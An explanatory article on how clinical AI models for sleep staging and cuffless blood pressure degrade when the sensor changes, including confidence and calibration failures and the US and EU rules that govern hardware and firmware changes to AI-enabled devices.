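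The intraclass correlation for N3 minutes, which measures how closely two methods agree on each person's amount, was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers cite an earlier study in which different sleep centres agreed even less, at 0.40, but this doesn't remove the bias. They suggest that the algorithm's threshold for slow-wave sleep may be too low and that a later version could correct it.

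A validation study should therefore report the average difference in minutes for each stage and plot every person's difference. The plot is needed because large errors in opposite directions can average to zero, as ZLab's results on the ZMax showed.

The study tested an algorithm built for this headband, so its results don't apply to other models that use the same signals. Technologists also fitted the headbands, and the researchers excluded three nights with poor headband signals, mostly because of a loose fit. When they counted those nights as complete failures, the 87.3% fell to 80.9%.

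### Does a model's own confidence give warning?

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the stage it predicts. In the worked example, the model's average confidence on the source device is 84%, which matches its accuracy. If a new device halves every wave, accuracy falls to 50%, but average confidence rises to 95%.

For example, an average N3 wave of 95 µV scores 0.1 × 95 − 7.5 = 2, which gives an N3 probability of 0.88. If its amplitude is halved to 47.5 µV, it scores −2.75, and the model labels it N2 with a probability of 0.94. The wrong label gets a higher probability than the correct one did because 47.5 µV is further from the 75 µV cut-off than 95 µV is.

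A safety check based on confidence would make the problem worse. If the software sent every epoch with a confidence below 70% to a human scorer, it would send 20% of epochs from the source device but only 1% from the new one.

Suppose a patient changes headbands soon after starting a new drug, and the report shows with high confidence throughout the night that deep sleep has almost disappeared. A clinician could blame the drug and stop a treatment that was working. A bias like the Waveband's could instead make a treatment seem to help. A patient who had PSG before treatment and wore the headband afterwards would appear to gain 26 minutes of deep sleep even if their sleep had not changed.

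When a model estimates blood pressure from the pulse, its error can also grow more than its estimated uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*, Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues (2026) trained networks on PPG from VitalDB, a hospital database, and tested them on other people from the same database and on four outside datasets. The networks estimated both blood pressure and their own uncertainty. The table gives systolic results in mmHg for the basic version.

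| Test data | People | Length of each segment | Average error | Stated uncertainty | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitalDB | 144 not used in training | 10 s | 12.8 | 10.9 | 98 |
| BCG | 40, mostly healthy, in a laboratory | 5 s | 13.6 | 11.1 | 137 |
| Sensors | 1,195 in intensive care | 5 s | 18.7 | 11.7 | 272 |
| UCI | 10,793 from a hospital database | 5 s | 19.8 | 12.2 | 254 |
| PPGBP | 218 with cardiovascular disease | 2.1 s | 19.3 | 12.6 | 193 |

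The interval score measures calibration, and lower is better. It is the width of the model's 95% interval plus 40 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. An interval 40 mmHg wide that misses the true value by 3 mmHg scores 160.

The model's average error was 51% higher on PPGBP than on VitalDB, but its stated uncertainty was only 15% higher, far too small an increase to show how much worse its estimates were.

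The outside datasets differ from the training data in patients, setting and segment length. Their average systolic pressure was also higher, at 121 to 134 mmHg compared with 115 in the training data, so a model whose estimates tended to stay near the training average would make larger errors. The equipment may differ too, but no dataset recorded the same people with two sensors. The study therefore shows that stated uncertainty can be unreliable on new data, but it doesn't show how much of the error a new sensor would cause.

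Training five networks and measuring how much they disagreed gave a better warning. This measure of uncertainty rose by 46% on PPGBP, where error rose by 36%, but by only 26% on the intensive-care data, where error rose by 49%. Disagreement would give little warning in the sleep example if all five networks had learned the same 75 µV cut-off.

Moulaeifard and colleagues also recalibrated the uncertainty estimates using 45 other people from VitalDB. This usually helped on the outside datasets, but a correction fitted to familiar data can be wrong on a new device. For one group of five networks, a recalibration method worsened the interval score on PPGBP from 126 to 576.

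### What US and EU rules require when hardware changes

In the United States, a manufacturer that introduces a new sensor or firmware version has to assess whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it could, a device cleared through the FDA's 510(k) route, as the Waveband was, generally needs a new 510(k). Higher-risk devices go through premarket approval, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that changes to them generally need a supplement to that approval.

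The FDA can authorise a plan for future changes along with an AI-enabled device, so the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current final guidance on how to do this. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes, describes how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks.

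The previous version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), gave examples that apply directly to device shift. A plan could cover different makes, models or versions of the equipment that supplies a signal, or a new way of normalising the data. The manufacturer should set pass criteria in advance and abandon a change that fails them.

Suppose a firmware update lowers a headband's upper filter limit from 35 to 18 Hz. If an authorised plan covers the update, the manufacturer runs the agreed tests and documents the results. Without a plan, it has to assess the update under the ordinary rules, and a filter that could change the predicted sleep stages might well require a new application. FDA officials stress in the webinar transcript *Final Guidance* (2025) that these plans are optional.

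The guidance is for manufacturers, so it doesn't include a procedure for clinics to test a new headband with software they already own. Separate FDA guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their use has been in draft since January 2025. Finishing it is a priority for fiscal year 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, many devices need certification from an independent organisation called a notified body. If that body has certified a device's technical documentation, the manufacturer needs its approval for changes that could affect safety or performance, which could include a new sensor or filter. Lawmakers are still debating a revision of the regulation, including its treatment of AI, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual & Digital Health Digest* (2026).

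The EU's AI Act will add a second set of requirements. A political agreement in May 2026 confirmed that AI-enabled medical devices can also count as high-risk systems under the Act, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the resulting amendments are now in force. The law firm Cooley says they delay the high-risk requirements for AI in medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

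From then on, a high-risk system will need a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment didn't cover and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. As in the United States, a manufacturer that expects to change sensors therefore has a reason to include the change in its original assessment.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes how the amendments clarify the scope of the grace period for products already on the market. The Act applies to these products only if their design changes significantly after the deadline, so replacing a sensor could bring an older product under the new rules.
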